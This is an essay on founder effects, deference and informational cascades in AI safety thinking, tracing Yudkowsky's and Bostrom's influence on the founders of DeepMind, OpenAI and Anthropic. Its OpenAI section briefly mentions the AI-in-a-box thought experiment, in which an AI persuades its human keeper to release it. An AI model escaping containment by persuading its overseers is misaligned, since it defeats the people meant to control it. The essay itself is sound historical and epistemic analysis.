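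Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, not because the stars controlled money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The reluctance explanation is also supported by citation data, since outside work grew by about 13% after the death of a star with above-average citations but by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one.

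Outsiders could also have stayed away because they expected a brilliant competitor to solve the problem first, even if they didn't defer to the competitor's opinions. Comparing more and less eminent stars can't separate these motives, and Azoulay and colleagues treat the comparison only as a correlation.

A star scientist's influence may also continue after their death. After the more cited stars died, work by outsiders grew by about 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, but did not clearly grow where more of them did. Other comparisons suggested that close-knit subfields were harder to enter, but the differences were too small to be sure of.

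The newcomers worked on the same central topics but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and they did not overturn their subfields. This suggests that a field with a founder effect might lose fresh approaches more than the correction of some large error. The study is a weaker guide to AI, because the stars led established subfields but had not necessarily founded them, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently.

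### Four explanations for the same agreement

Founder effects are easy to confuse with other processes that produce agreement, such as path dependence, in which early choices make it hard to switch later. At a hypothetical lab called Larkfield, all eight founders expected a hard takeoff, a very fast intelligence explosion. Fifteen years later the lab has 300 employees, and 90% of them expect one too, compared with 30% of AI researchers elsewhere.

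| Explanation | What happened at Larkfield | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder effect | No founder knew the case for a slower takeoff, and new staff never came across it | Staff cannot state the best arguments for a slower takeoff |
| Prestige bias | New staff knew both cases and sided with the admired chief scientist | Opinions shift when the chief scientist's opinion does |
| Path dependence | The founders built their plans and contracts around a hard takeoff | Doubts spread among the staff, but the plans stay the same |
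| Selective hiring | Interviewers turned sceptics away, or sceptics did not apply | Recruits already expect a hard takeoff on their first day |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The founder effect explains why Larkfield's opinions started out narrow, and the other three can explain why they stayed that way. More than one explanation may apply to the Stanford firms, since changing a founder's blueprint was expensive and founders also chose who joined.

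A survey of Larkfield's current staff would show that 90% expect a hard takeoff, but not why. An explanation would also require knowing what people believed when they arrived and how their views changed afterwards. The staff might have studied both sides carefully and found the case for a hard takeoff stronger.

### Did Yudkowsky have founder effects on AI safety?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work for MIRI, calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI and attributes several "founder effects" to him in *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay from November 2025. Benson-Tilsen tentatively suggests that Yudkowsky's influence led people trying to reduce the risk to put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means persuading everyone not to build AGI.

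Benson-Tilsen does not put all the blame on Yudkowsky. Many people relied on Yudkowsky's judgement, so they all made the same mistake. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of his own work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. If asked in 2016 why he was working on it, he would have given a long argument about understanding the design of AI systems. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting and "I know math". He still thinks the long argument was true and useful. As a remedy, he proposes that people say openly when they are deferring.

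Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected in the comments to the description of Yudkowsky as the best strategist. According to Dai, Yudkowsky:

- aimed to win through technology without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try the same;
- thought a small team could win a race to build AI while also making it safe;
- expected faster progress on hard problems, including decision theory, than anyone has made;
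- encouraged too much deference by writing very confidently and not discouraging it; and
- still pays too little attention to dangers other than an AI with the wrong goals taking over.

Dai said that these mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had argued against them. He thought people didn't need to defer, because anyone planning a career in AI safety could first have become an expert on these questions. He later suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions and that people had wrongly trusted him to choose the strategy as well.

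Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could take a career to master, and that a young newcomer could not master them all. He also thought that Yudkowsky could be the best strategist and still receive too much deference. He said he had never meant to defend that deference, and that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. When Dai asked why he himself had deferred, Benson-Tilsen agreed that his age and an ordinary wish to defer had played a part. He denied that being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky had founded was a reason, and said the salary had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

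These answers fit prestige bias better than a founder effect in Mayr's sense. If Dai was already publishing objections, they were available to the early community. Its members mostly followed Yudkowsky anyway.

The remark "I know math" suggests something closer to a real founder effect. Given what Yudkowsky wrote about, his early readers were probably more often programmers and mathematicians than campaigners. Such a group might choose technical research because its members had the skills for it, even if none of them deferred to anyone.

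It is harder to say whether the choice was a mistake. Benson-Tilsen offers no evidence that a public campaign against AGI would have worked in 2010, when few people thought anyone could build it. He also credits Yudkowsky, through LessWrong and its community, with doing more than anyone else to make such a campaign possible now.

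## Deference and argument: what separates them

Benson-Tilsen had a good argument for working on decision theory, but it was not his main reason. Being able to state an argument is therefore poor evidence that a belief depends on it. It is more useful to ask what would make the person give up the belief.

### A definition

A belief rests on deference to the extent that it would change if someone the believer admires changed their mind, and on argument to the extent that it would change if someone refuted the argument for it.

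The test works only if Yudkowsky's opinion and the arguments change separately. If he announced that AI was safe and published a convincing proof, everyone who read the proof might switch, whether or not they had been deferring to him. To isolate the effect of deference, he would have to change his mind without giving a reason. The effect of argument would show in how a believer responds to a refutation that they understand but Yudkowsky rejects.

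Suppose two engineers, Priya and Tom, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60%. If Yudkowsky renounced his view without explanation, Priya would drop to 50% and Tom to 20%. If someone refuted the main argument but Yudkowsky kept his view, Priya would drop to 15% and Tom to 55%. Priya believes mostly because of the argument, while Tom is mostly deferring to Yudkowsky. A survey would still record the same answer from both.

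Priya is right to adjust her belief a little when Yudkowsky recants, since he may have found a flaw that she missed. Some beliefs would survive both changes, because the person may have other arguments for the belief or may have built a career on it.

### Mixed cases

A newcomer might accept that AI is dangerous because she trusts Yudkowsky, learn the argument afterwards, and be able to teach it two years later. Her belief began as deference, but it now rests on the argument if refuting that argument would change her mind.

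People may be wrong about whether an argument persuaded them or they deferred to the person making it. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), one reader warns that people who hear a forecast backed by technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them, when they only used them as an excuse to defer. Sam Clarke, who studied deference on AI forecasts, replied that he had done this "loads".

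Someone who loses an argument and then looks for another with the same conclusion may be deferring to others. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen describes people who object to reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction. After conceding that one objection fails, they stay uncomfortable until they think of another. He suspects that many of them are deferring to society's disapproval, but says some may have sound intuitions they can't yet put into words.

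A mathematician who uses a colleague's theorem without checking the proof is both deferring and relying on argument. She would drop the theorem if the colleague withdrew it or if someone else found a gap in the proof. Scientists constantly trust work they haven't checked, and this does little harm as long as somebody has checked each step. Trust is riskier where nobody can check, as with claims about what a superintelligence would want.

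Deference can also end when evidence becomes available. A student who took a teacher's word in 2015 that AI would one day write working software has since seen it happen, and would not change his mind if the teacher now took it back. The prediction's success doesn't show that he had good reason to believe it in 2015, and it gives only limited support to the teacher's other predictions.

### When deferring is reasonable

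Nobody can master every question, so everyone has to defer sometimes. Joey Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, argues that how much to defer depends on how much a person knows and how much time they plan to spend on the question. Someone who has never looked under a car's bonnet should trust the mechanic, while a hobbyist with thousands of hours of practice may know more than the mechanic about a rare part. Similarly, a donor who has read one book on effective altruism does well to follow GiveWell's recommendations. But a donor who has worked in the movement for years and knows of good projects that its grant-makers have missed wastes that knowledge by leaving the choice to them.

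Savoie also distinguishes questions of fact from questions of value. Donors have strong reason to trust GiveWell's research on which charities save lives. They have less reason to adopt its view of how to weigh saving a life against raising people's incomes, because GiveWell itself is much less confident in that view.

How much someone should defer also depends on their job. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (written in 2022) says that researchers who hope to make discoveries should be especially reluctant to defer on their own specialty. If someone they trust is confident of a surprising claim, they should take that as a reason to investigate it, not to agree. A lab's chief executive can't investigate every claim, but if the lab's alignment researchers also defer on alignment, nobody at the lab will have checked the claims about alignment that it accepts.

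In an essay, Benson-Tilsen adds that people who borrow an opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they can't tell which new evidence matters. Someone who expects a hard takeoff only because Yudkowsky does won't know whether modern AI's need for huge amounts of computing power should change their mind.

### Why ten followers count as one witness

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten researchers judges such claims correctly 70% of the time. If one researcher accepts it, the odds that it is true become 7 to 3. If all ten accept it independently, the odds multiply:

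(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

If nine of them are only repeating what the tenth said, the odds are still 7 to 3, the same as for one witness.

Real groups fall between these extremes. Researchers who work separately may still read the same books and make the same mistakes. Followers add some evidence if each has checked that the source is reliable, but almost none if they chose the source because others had. Benson-Tilsen warns that choosing sources this way makes a group count the same evidence several times.

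Listeners can also go wrong if they hear only a conclusion. In a comment on Savoie's essay, a reader called Emrik imagines two equally rational people who start with odds of 1 to 6 on a claim, or 14%. Each then sees independent evidence, and one reaches 2 to 1 (67%) while the other reaches 1 to 2 (33%). The evidence multiplied one person's odds by 12 and the other's by 3, so together it multiplies the starting odds by 36, giving 6 to 1, or 86%. Averaging their two conclusions would give only 50%. The more optimistic person should therefore become more confident after hearing from the one who sounds sceptical. If both had seen the same evidence, neither would have had a reason to move so far.

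Some forecasters try to keep their own evidence separate from other people's opinions. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one says they usually state probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, to avoid starting a chain of deference. They add that their own views are hard to separate from deference because those views come from talking to many people.

### How a group settles on the wrong answer

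A group can lose its independent judgement even if nobody in it is especially admired. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has one private piece of evidence and can see earlier people's choices but not their evidence. An informational cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to ignore their own evidence and follow the earlier choices.

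Suppose the question is whether to accept a claim that is in fact true, and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time:

1. Ana goes first and follows her evidence.
2. Boris makes the same choice as Ana if his evidence agrees with it. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Chen follows Ana and Boris if they made the same choice, whatever his own evidence suggests. If they split, he learns nothing from them and is in the position Ana was in.

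Chen's behaviour is rational. If Ana and Boris both accepted the claim, Ana's evidence must have favoured it and Boris's probably did. Two acceptances are about three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Chen's contrary evidence counts against the claim by a factor of only 2.3, so he should still think it 57% likely to be true. Because he would have accepted it whatever his evidence, his choice gives the fourth person no information. That person and everyone afterwards therefore face the same calculation as Chen.

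The possible results for Ana and Boris are:

- both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595
- both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195
- split: 0.21

After a split, the next two people start again. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.247

A majority vote of people who judge separately does much better once there are more than a few of them:

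| Who decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person | 30% |
| A long sequence of people who see earlier choices | 24.7% |
| Majority of 3 independent people | 21.6% |
| Majority of 11 independent people | 7.8% |
| Majority of 21 independent people | 2.6% |

Adding people to the sequence hardly helps. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is only 0.04%, and once one has started, additional people add no information.

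A group can become less accurate when a slightly better judge goes first. If Ana is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, Boris should always copy her, and so should everyone after him. The group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A new field could have this problem if its best-informed member speaks first and others accept their conclusion without checking it.

Cascades break easily, though, because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public finding can break one even if it is weaker than one person's private evidence. When each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance that the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade is 81%. It rises to 86% if the group gets an average of one piece of public evidence along the way, and to 98% if it gets ten. A belief that survives strong public evidence against it is therefore unlikely to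 be a simple cascade. People may hold it because they admire its source or because the arguments for it are good.

The model fits research on AI only partly. Researchers publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, and a group that can see everyone's evidence will change its mind once enough contrary evidence builds up. Forecasters can also give a probability instead of a yes or no, and later theoretical work found that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range. Cascades are a bigger danger for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join a lab. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of further research, which suggests that watching others can pool information well in some conditions and block learning in others.

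### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

In spring 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could at best "die with dignity". That June, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else intelligent who had spent a lot of time on AI risk. He mostly left Yudkowsky's arguments aside and looked at his forecasts:

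- Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team with little computing power finding a few key insights and setting off an intelligence explosion. Progress since then has depended on vast amounts of computing power and data.
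- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps.

Garfinkel considered the nanotechnology and 2001 forecasts clear failures and the later ones overconfident. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. He admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better, and he noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of per cent.

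A list of Yudkowsky's mistakes can't establish how often he is wrong. But he had been very confident about a similar danger before and was wrong, which is a good reason not to accept an estimate merely because he sounds sure. Garfinkel also claimed that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than other experts. Supporting that claim requires comparing him with them, and Garfinkel later conceded that he had not argued for it well enough.

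Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called that claim "transparently false". He said that most people without such a list of failures had never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also thought it telling that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because if people moved out of deference to Yudkowsky, their agreement adds little to his own opinion.

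Garfinkel replied that original thinkers don't necessarily give reliable probabilities. Someone can be the first to notice a danger and still badly misjudge its size. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's worldview substantial weight.

Ngo used "worldview" to mean a set of beliefs that support one another, and he thought it a mistake to borrow them one at a time. As an example, Rohin Shah of DeepMind said he had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If that were right, preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction would matter in only one future in 10,000, so a funder who deferred to Yudkowsky might move almost all its biosecurity money to AI. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky also seems to think money can do little to make AI safe. A funder who accepted both beliefs would have much less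 reason to move the money.

Ngo also tried to show that the exact weight matters less than people think. Suppose a project is useful only if certain claims of Yudkowsky's are right. Yudkowsky puts the chance at 90% and everyone else at 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and gives it a weight of 30% gets:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The project looks about twice as good as it would if the funder ignored Yudkowsky, but Ngo thought a factor of two should rarely decide a grant in such an uncertain field. Shah called this a "crazy" way to compare projects. The calculation leaves out that people with different worldviews can disagree a thousandfold about how much good a project would do.

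Ngo's and Shah's views were closer by the end. Ngo preferred to choose several people to listen to, give each a weight, and divide the budget among their favoured projects accordingly. Shah thought this reasonable but pointed out that cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of the budget. Forecasting records would still matter under this method, because a funder needs some basis for setting the weights.

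A later forecast counts in Yudkowsky's favour. He and Paul Christiano had disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16% and Christiano's as below 8%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, as Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's, but this is modest evidence, and Christiano had written in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

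### Does effective altruism have a culture of deference?

Savoie thought effective altruism had a strong culture of deference. He often met people who were deeply involved in the movement but had never investigated for themselves which cause to support or which career to choose.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in the comments, "Compared to what other cultures?" He suspected the law students and graduate students he had known deferred just as much but didn't mention it. Effective altruists expect one another to give reasons, so they say whom they are relying on. Another commenter, Judith, replied that the movement should be judged by the standards it claims for itself. Kokotajlo accepted this and said most members should defer less, especially about when AGI will arrive.

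A commenter called oh54321 found it suspicious that so many effective altruists are longtermists, reasoning that experts have no great advantage in moral philosophy, so people who thought for themselves should reach many different conclusions. But people who already find longtermism convincing may be more likely to join the movement, which could produce the same agreement even if nobody deferred.

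Stefan Schubert thought that many effective altruists deferred too little. He argued that most people overrate their own opinions and that critics of the movement often raise objections that intelligent people have already considered at length. Savoie answered that hours of thought are a poor guide to who deserves deference, because research institutes hire people who already hold particular views and outsiders overestimate how carefully anyone has examined a question.

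Savoie also named two organisations that he thought had turned out extremely valuable despite experienced people advising against them. One was Charity Entrepreneurship, the charity incubator he co-founded. The other was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed five months later. A jury convicted its founder of fraud in 2023.

Almost all of this debate relied on anecdotes, but in October 2022 Clarke and McCaffary asked 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). The most common responses were answers that amounted to "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the question for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next.

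The survey suggests that Yudkowsky was not the main authority on this question by 2022. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions, which suggests that the community had fewer independent sources than the number of people it deferred to. But the respondents chose to take part, and some may have liked to say that they thought for themselves. They also had to decide what counted as deferring and what counted as an independent view, and they may have decided differently.

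### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

People who discover that a belief spread by copying should rely on the evidence that remains. In the example of the ten researchers, learning that nine had copied the tenth reduces the odds that the claim is true from 4,800:1 to 7:3. Learning that the tenth had taken the claim from a novel reduces them to 1:1, where they stood before anyone gave an opinion. Neither discovery makes the claim more likely to be false than true. Someone who has independently found a good argument for it can keep believing it.

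The origin of a belief can still be a problem for people who weigh the arguments themselves, if the group has collected arguments mostly on one side. Garfinkel notes that the people who have thought longest about AI risk may overestimate it on average because of who ends up in that group. Someone who finds the case weak after a week is likely to work on something else and may never publish a rebuttal. A newcomer who reads everything available could reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

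The same caution applies to the many AI researchers who once dismissed AGI. If some of them dismissed it because their colleagues did, their agreement was weaker evidence than if each had judged the question independently.

### Three markers of deference

Researchers can look at what people who adopted an assumption said and did, since they can't rerun the history of the labs with a Yudkowsky who held different views.

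The reasons adopters gave at the time are the easiest evidence to find. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends saying things like "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", but a company is unlikely to be so frank in public. Founders may also misremember or misunderstand why they believed something. A stated argument is better evidence if the adopter changed it, found a weakness in it or explained why the objections failed, since people who only repeat an argument rarely do these things.

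How adopters respond to rebuttals is better evidence of whether they were deferring or persuaded by argument. Garfinkel reports that by 2022 many people in the field no longer found the arguments for a sudden takeoff convincing. Yudkowsky still defended those arguments, so these people were probably responding to criticism of them rather than deferring to him. Many still worried about AI. They may have had good arguments that did not depend on a sudden takeoff, or kept the conclusion and looked for new reasons. If they became less confident after rejecting an important argument, that would suggest the argument had mattered to them.

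The clearest sign of deference is people changing their view when their source does, but sources rarely change position, and they usually give reasons when they do. Yudkowsky's "die with dignity" essay is a partial example. Garfinkel saw the strong reaction to it as a sign of deference because the essay contained little new argument, although nobody measured how many readers changed their estimates. People who keep a belief after its source has abandoned it are no longer deferring to that person, but they may not be relying on an argument either. A lab that goes on building AGI after Yudkowsky has called for a halt is not deferring to him about whether to build it, but it may be continuing because investors expect a return rather than because it has a good argument.

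## How the ideas reached DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Emails, forum posts and university records can show what the labs' founders read, whom they knew and where their first money came from, but seldom why anyone changed their mind. A link between a founding thinker and a lab counts as documented if someone involved recorded it at the time, reported if a participant or journalist described it later, and inferred if the only evidence is timing, similar ideas or mutual acquaintances. These grades describe only the evidence for contact, and even documented contact may have had no effect on what a founder believed.

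### DeepMind

Shane Legg had a connection to Yudkowsky's circle before DeepMind existed. He completed his PhD thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), in June 2008 and then won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to the notice for his talk *Machine super intelligence* (2009). The prize is good evidence that people around the institute knew his work, but it can't have shaped the thesis, which he had already finished.

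Legg's thesis comes from a different tradition. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a general mathematical method for predicting sequences, and in the late 1990s Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, extended it to an agent that both predicts and acts. Legg studied what such agents could do with unlimited computing power. Only one of the aims in his abstract is close to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns: to consider the "big picture implications" of superintelligent machines and whether they deserved more study. The outline of his 2009 talk ended by asking whether building such a machine was a good idea. It is only an inference that Legg took this question from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, since other writers had raised it before them.

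In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He had taken the 2028 date from Kurzweil years before LessWrong opened, according to what he told TIME more than two decades later.

Legg seems to have been surer of the middle date than of the range around it. In a blog post on the last day of 2011, he described his forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. Its mean was 2028 and its peak was 2025. If the curve starts on the day of the post, it implies a 90% chance by about 2036. His two forecasts from that year therefore share a middle date of 2028, but their 90% dates are about fourteen years apart.

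His other answers in the interview only partly overlap with the circle's views. He named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. But he did not expect a human-level machine to start an intelligence explosion by itself. He thought the people who understood it would probably scale it up well beyond human ability first, and that its later self-improvement could be very fast or impossible. He also saw a "chicken and egg" problem in making AGI safe before anyone knew how it would work. He was probably not merely deferring to Yudkowsky, since he disagreed with him on such central points.

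All three DeepMind founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, whose best-known service to the company was introducing Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). Hassabis had been preparing for a year. He planned to win Thiel's attention at a 2010 party at Thiel's San Francisco house by talking about chess, which both men loved. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), becoming DeepMind's first major investors.

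LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, adds that Hassabis met Thiel through an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. It describes Yudkowsky in almost the same words as Metz and colleagues do, so the two accounts may not be independent. The evidence for the introduction is therefore reporting rather than documents. The introduction brought the founders money to pursue AGI, an idea they already had.

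Hassabis had heroes outside the circle. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the fictional boy on whom a war between humans and aliens depends.

Legg told TIME that he often talked to DeepMind job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it could be, to "see how they react to it". Many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and he thought it important that applicants could be comfortable with it. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

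Such interviews could preserve a founder effect by keeping sceptics out. But Legg did not say that applicants had to agree with him, or how many he turned down. By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of the staff, had joined a group he had started for employees interested in AGI. If the interviews had strongly favoured enthusiasts, a larger share might have joined. However, by then DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, whose employees had been hired differently.

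### OpenAI

Elon Musk seems to have picked up part of his fear of AI from DeepMind. Around 2012, over lunch at SpaceX, he told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of that. He soon invested in DeepMind.

The circle's influence on Sam Altman is better documented. In early 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, he published two blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could kill everyone without being evil, simply because it needed resources that people were using. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

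Altman also had his own reasons. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. His adviser had told him that, based on brain research, computer scientists might need to find only one algorithm. These details suggest that he had thought about the argument and connected it to what he already knew.

In the second post, Altman called on governments to regulate the technology by monitoring progress, requiring safeguards and funding safety research. He doubted that safeguards would stop anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link, and he referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". Yudkowsky had made these famous with a role-playing exercise in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. At the end of the post, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts,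 including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran MIRI) and Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"). The posts show that Altman knew both Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas and had direct contact with MIRI's head, but they don't show what the readers contributed.

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to suggest a project that could develop advanced AI before Google did. On 24 June he sent Musk a plan for the lab's mission, staff and governance, and Musk answered, "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, which Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI made public.

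Musk tells the story differently. At the trial in April 2026, he testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Metz and colleagues place that insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If they have the date right, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan, so the quarrel may have made him more determined but did not start the plan.

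An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the court did not decide who was right about the founding. The old emails are more useful than the testimony for the history of ideas, because the people who wrote them were not trying to win a lawsuit.

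One exchange shows the founders discussing an argument from the circle. Days after OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* attacked its plan to publish its research. The blog's author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, is one of the rationalist community's best-known writers. He drew heavily on Bostrom:

1. A careful developer takes time to test an AI and a careless one does not, so the careless developer will win a fair race.
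2. If the careful developer publishes its discoveries, the careless one can use them at once.
3. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, this does little harm, and openness stops one company from gaining too much power.
4. If there is a hard takeoff and control is difficult, the careless developer's AI could destroy humanity before anyone can respond.
5. The danger in the fourth step is so much worse than a powerful company that publishing isn't worth the risk.

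On 2 January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He correctly identified the argument's two conditions, a hard takeoff and a safe AI being harder to build than an unsafe one, but did not dispute them or say how likely he thought they were. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, but he still wanted to share everything for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

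This exchange shows that an argument from a rationalist blog reached OpenAI's founders and that they understood it without further explanation. It is weaker evidence that the essay changed their plans. In June 2015 Altman had already told Musk that they would keep discussing which work to make public. In November he had proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Secrecy also helps a company compete, so the founders had more than one reason to like Sutskever's conclusion.

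OpenAI dropped at least one of its founders' beliefs. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that nobody could yet build AI because "we lack key ideas", and that large computer clusters were useful but less important. Yudkowsky had taken a similar view in his 2008 debate with Hanson. OpenAI's researchers could test this view, and the results changed their minds. The company later made its name by training ever larger models with ever more computing power.

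In 2023 Altman gave Yudkowsky a much larger role than the early documents do. In a post on 3 February, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and was "critical in the decision to start openai". In the Spectator article *The end is nigh*, Alton treats this credit as sincere. But Yudkowsky thinks faster progress towards AGI is a disaster, so Altman may have been teasing him. Altman was also recalling events from more than seven years earlier, and his 2015 posts name Bostrom but not Yudkowsky. Altman was there, so his 2023 account deserves some weight, but less than his 2015 posts.

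The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further. He thinks one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worries about AI was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who repeated the idea without endorsing it. But large companies were already bidding for AI researchers. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students after bidding against Baidu and Microsoft, as Metz and colleagues recount. Without the circle, large AI labs would probably still have emerged, but they might not have talked about superintelligence from the start.

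Contact with the circle did not always produce agreement. Before OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, Altman shared a draft with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. In comments he later published, Soares agreed with much of it, though not all. He endorsed a sentence committing OpenAI to act as if the risks were existential, and agreed that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly.

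Soares objected mostly to the plan. Altman wanted OpenAI to release weaker systems first so that it could learn from them. Soares answered that this would not help with dangers that people get only one chance to handle, and that it looked like an excuse to go on doing enjoyable work. Altman also wanted society to share access to AGI widely and fairly. Soares compared early wide access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". Altman kept his sentence about sharing access unchanged, but he deleted another after Soares said its idea would fail unless the early systems were already very well aligned.

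Soares concluded that Altman had accommodated other people's views without engaging enough to change his own on the main disagreements. This is only Soares's account. Still, Altman heard the objections from MIRI's head and kept his plan, so it seems unlikely that he was deferring to the institute. He may have had good answers to the objections, or he may have kept the plan because his company needed to release products.

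### Anthropic

The acknowledgements in Altman's second post show that Dario Amodei was discussing the dangers of superhuman AI with him before OpenAI existed. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei had ties to effective altruists and disliked OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft because he thought it made the lab too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, according to five people familiar with the matter, and left after they failed. The journalist Karen Hao, in the *Gods and Demons* chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, traces the split to a disagreement over how seriously to take the chance that AI could devastate civilisation. Nolan's sources gave a similar main reason.

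Anthropic's first investors had closer ties to the circle than OpenAI's did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI through Yudkowsky's writings, led its first round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy gave away, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran FTX, led the next round of $580 million in 2022. Anthropic's announcements at the time document these investments. Tallinn had also invested in DeepMind, though not in its first round, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

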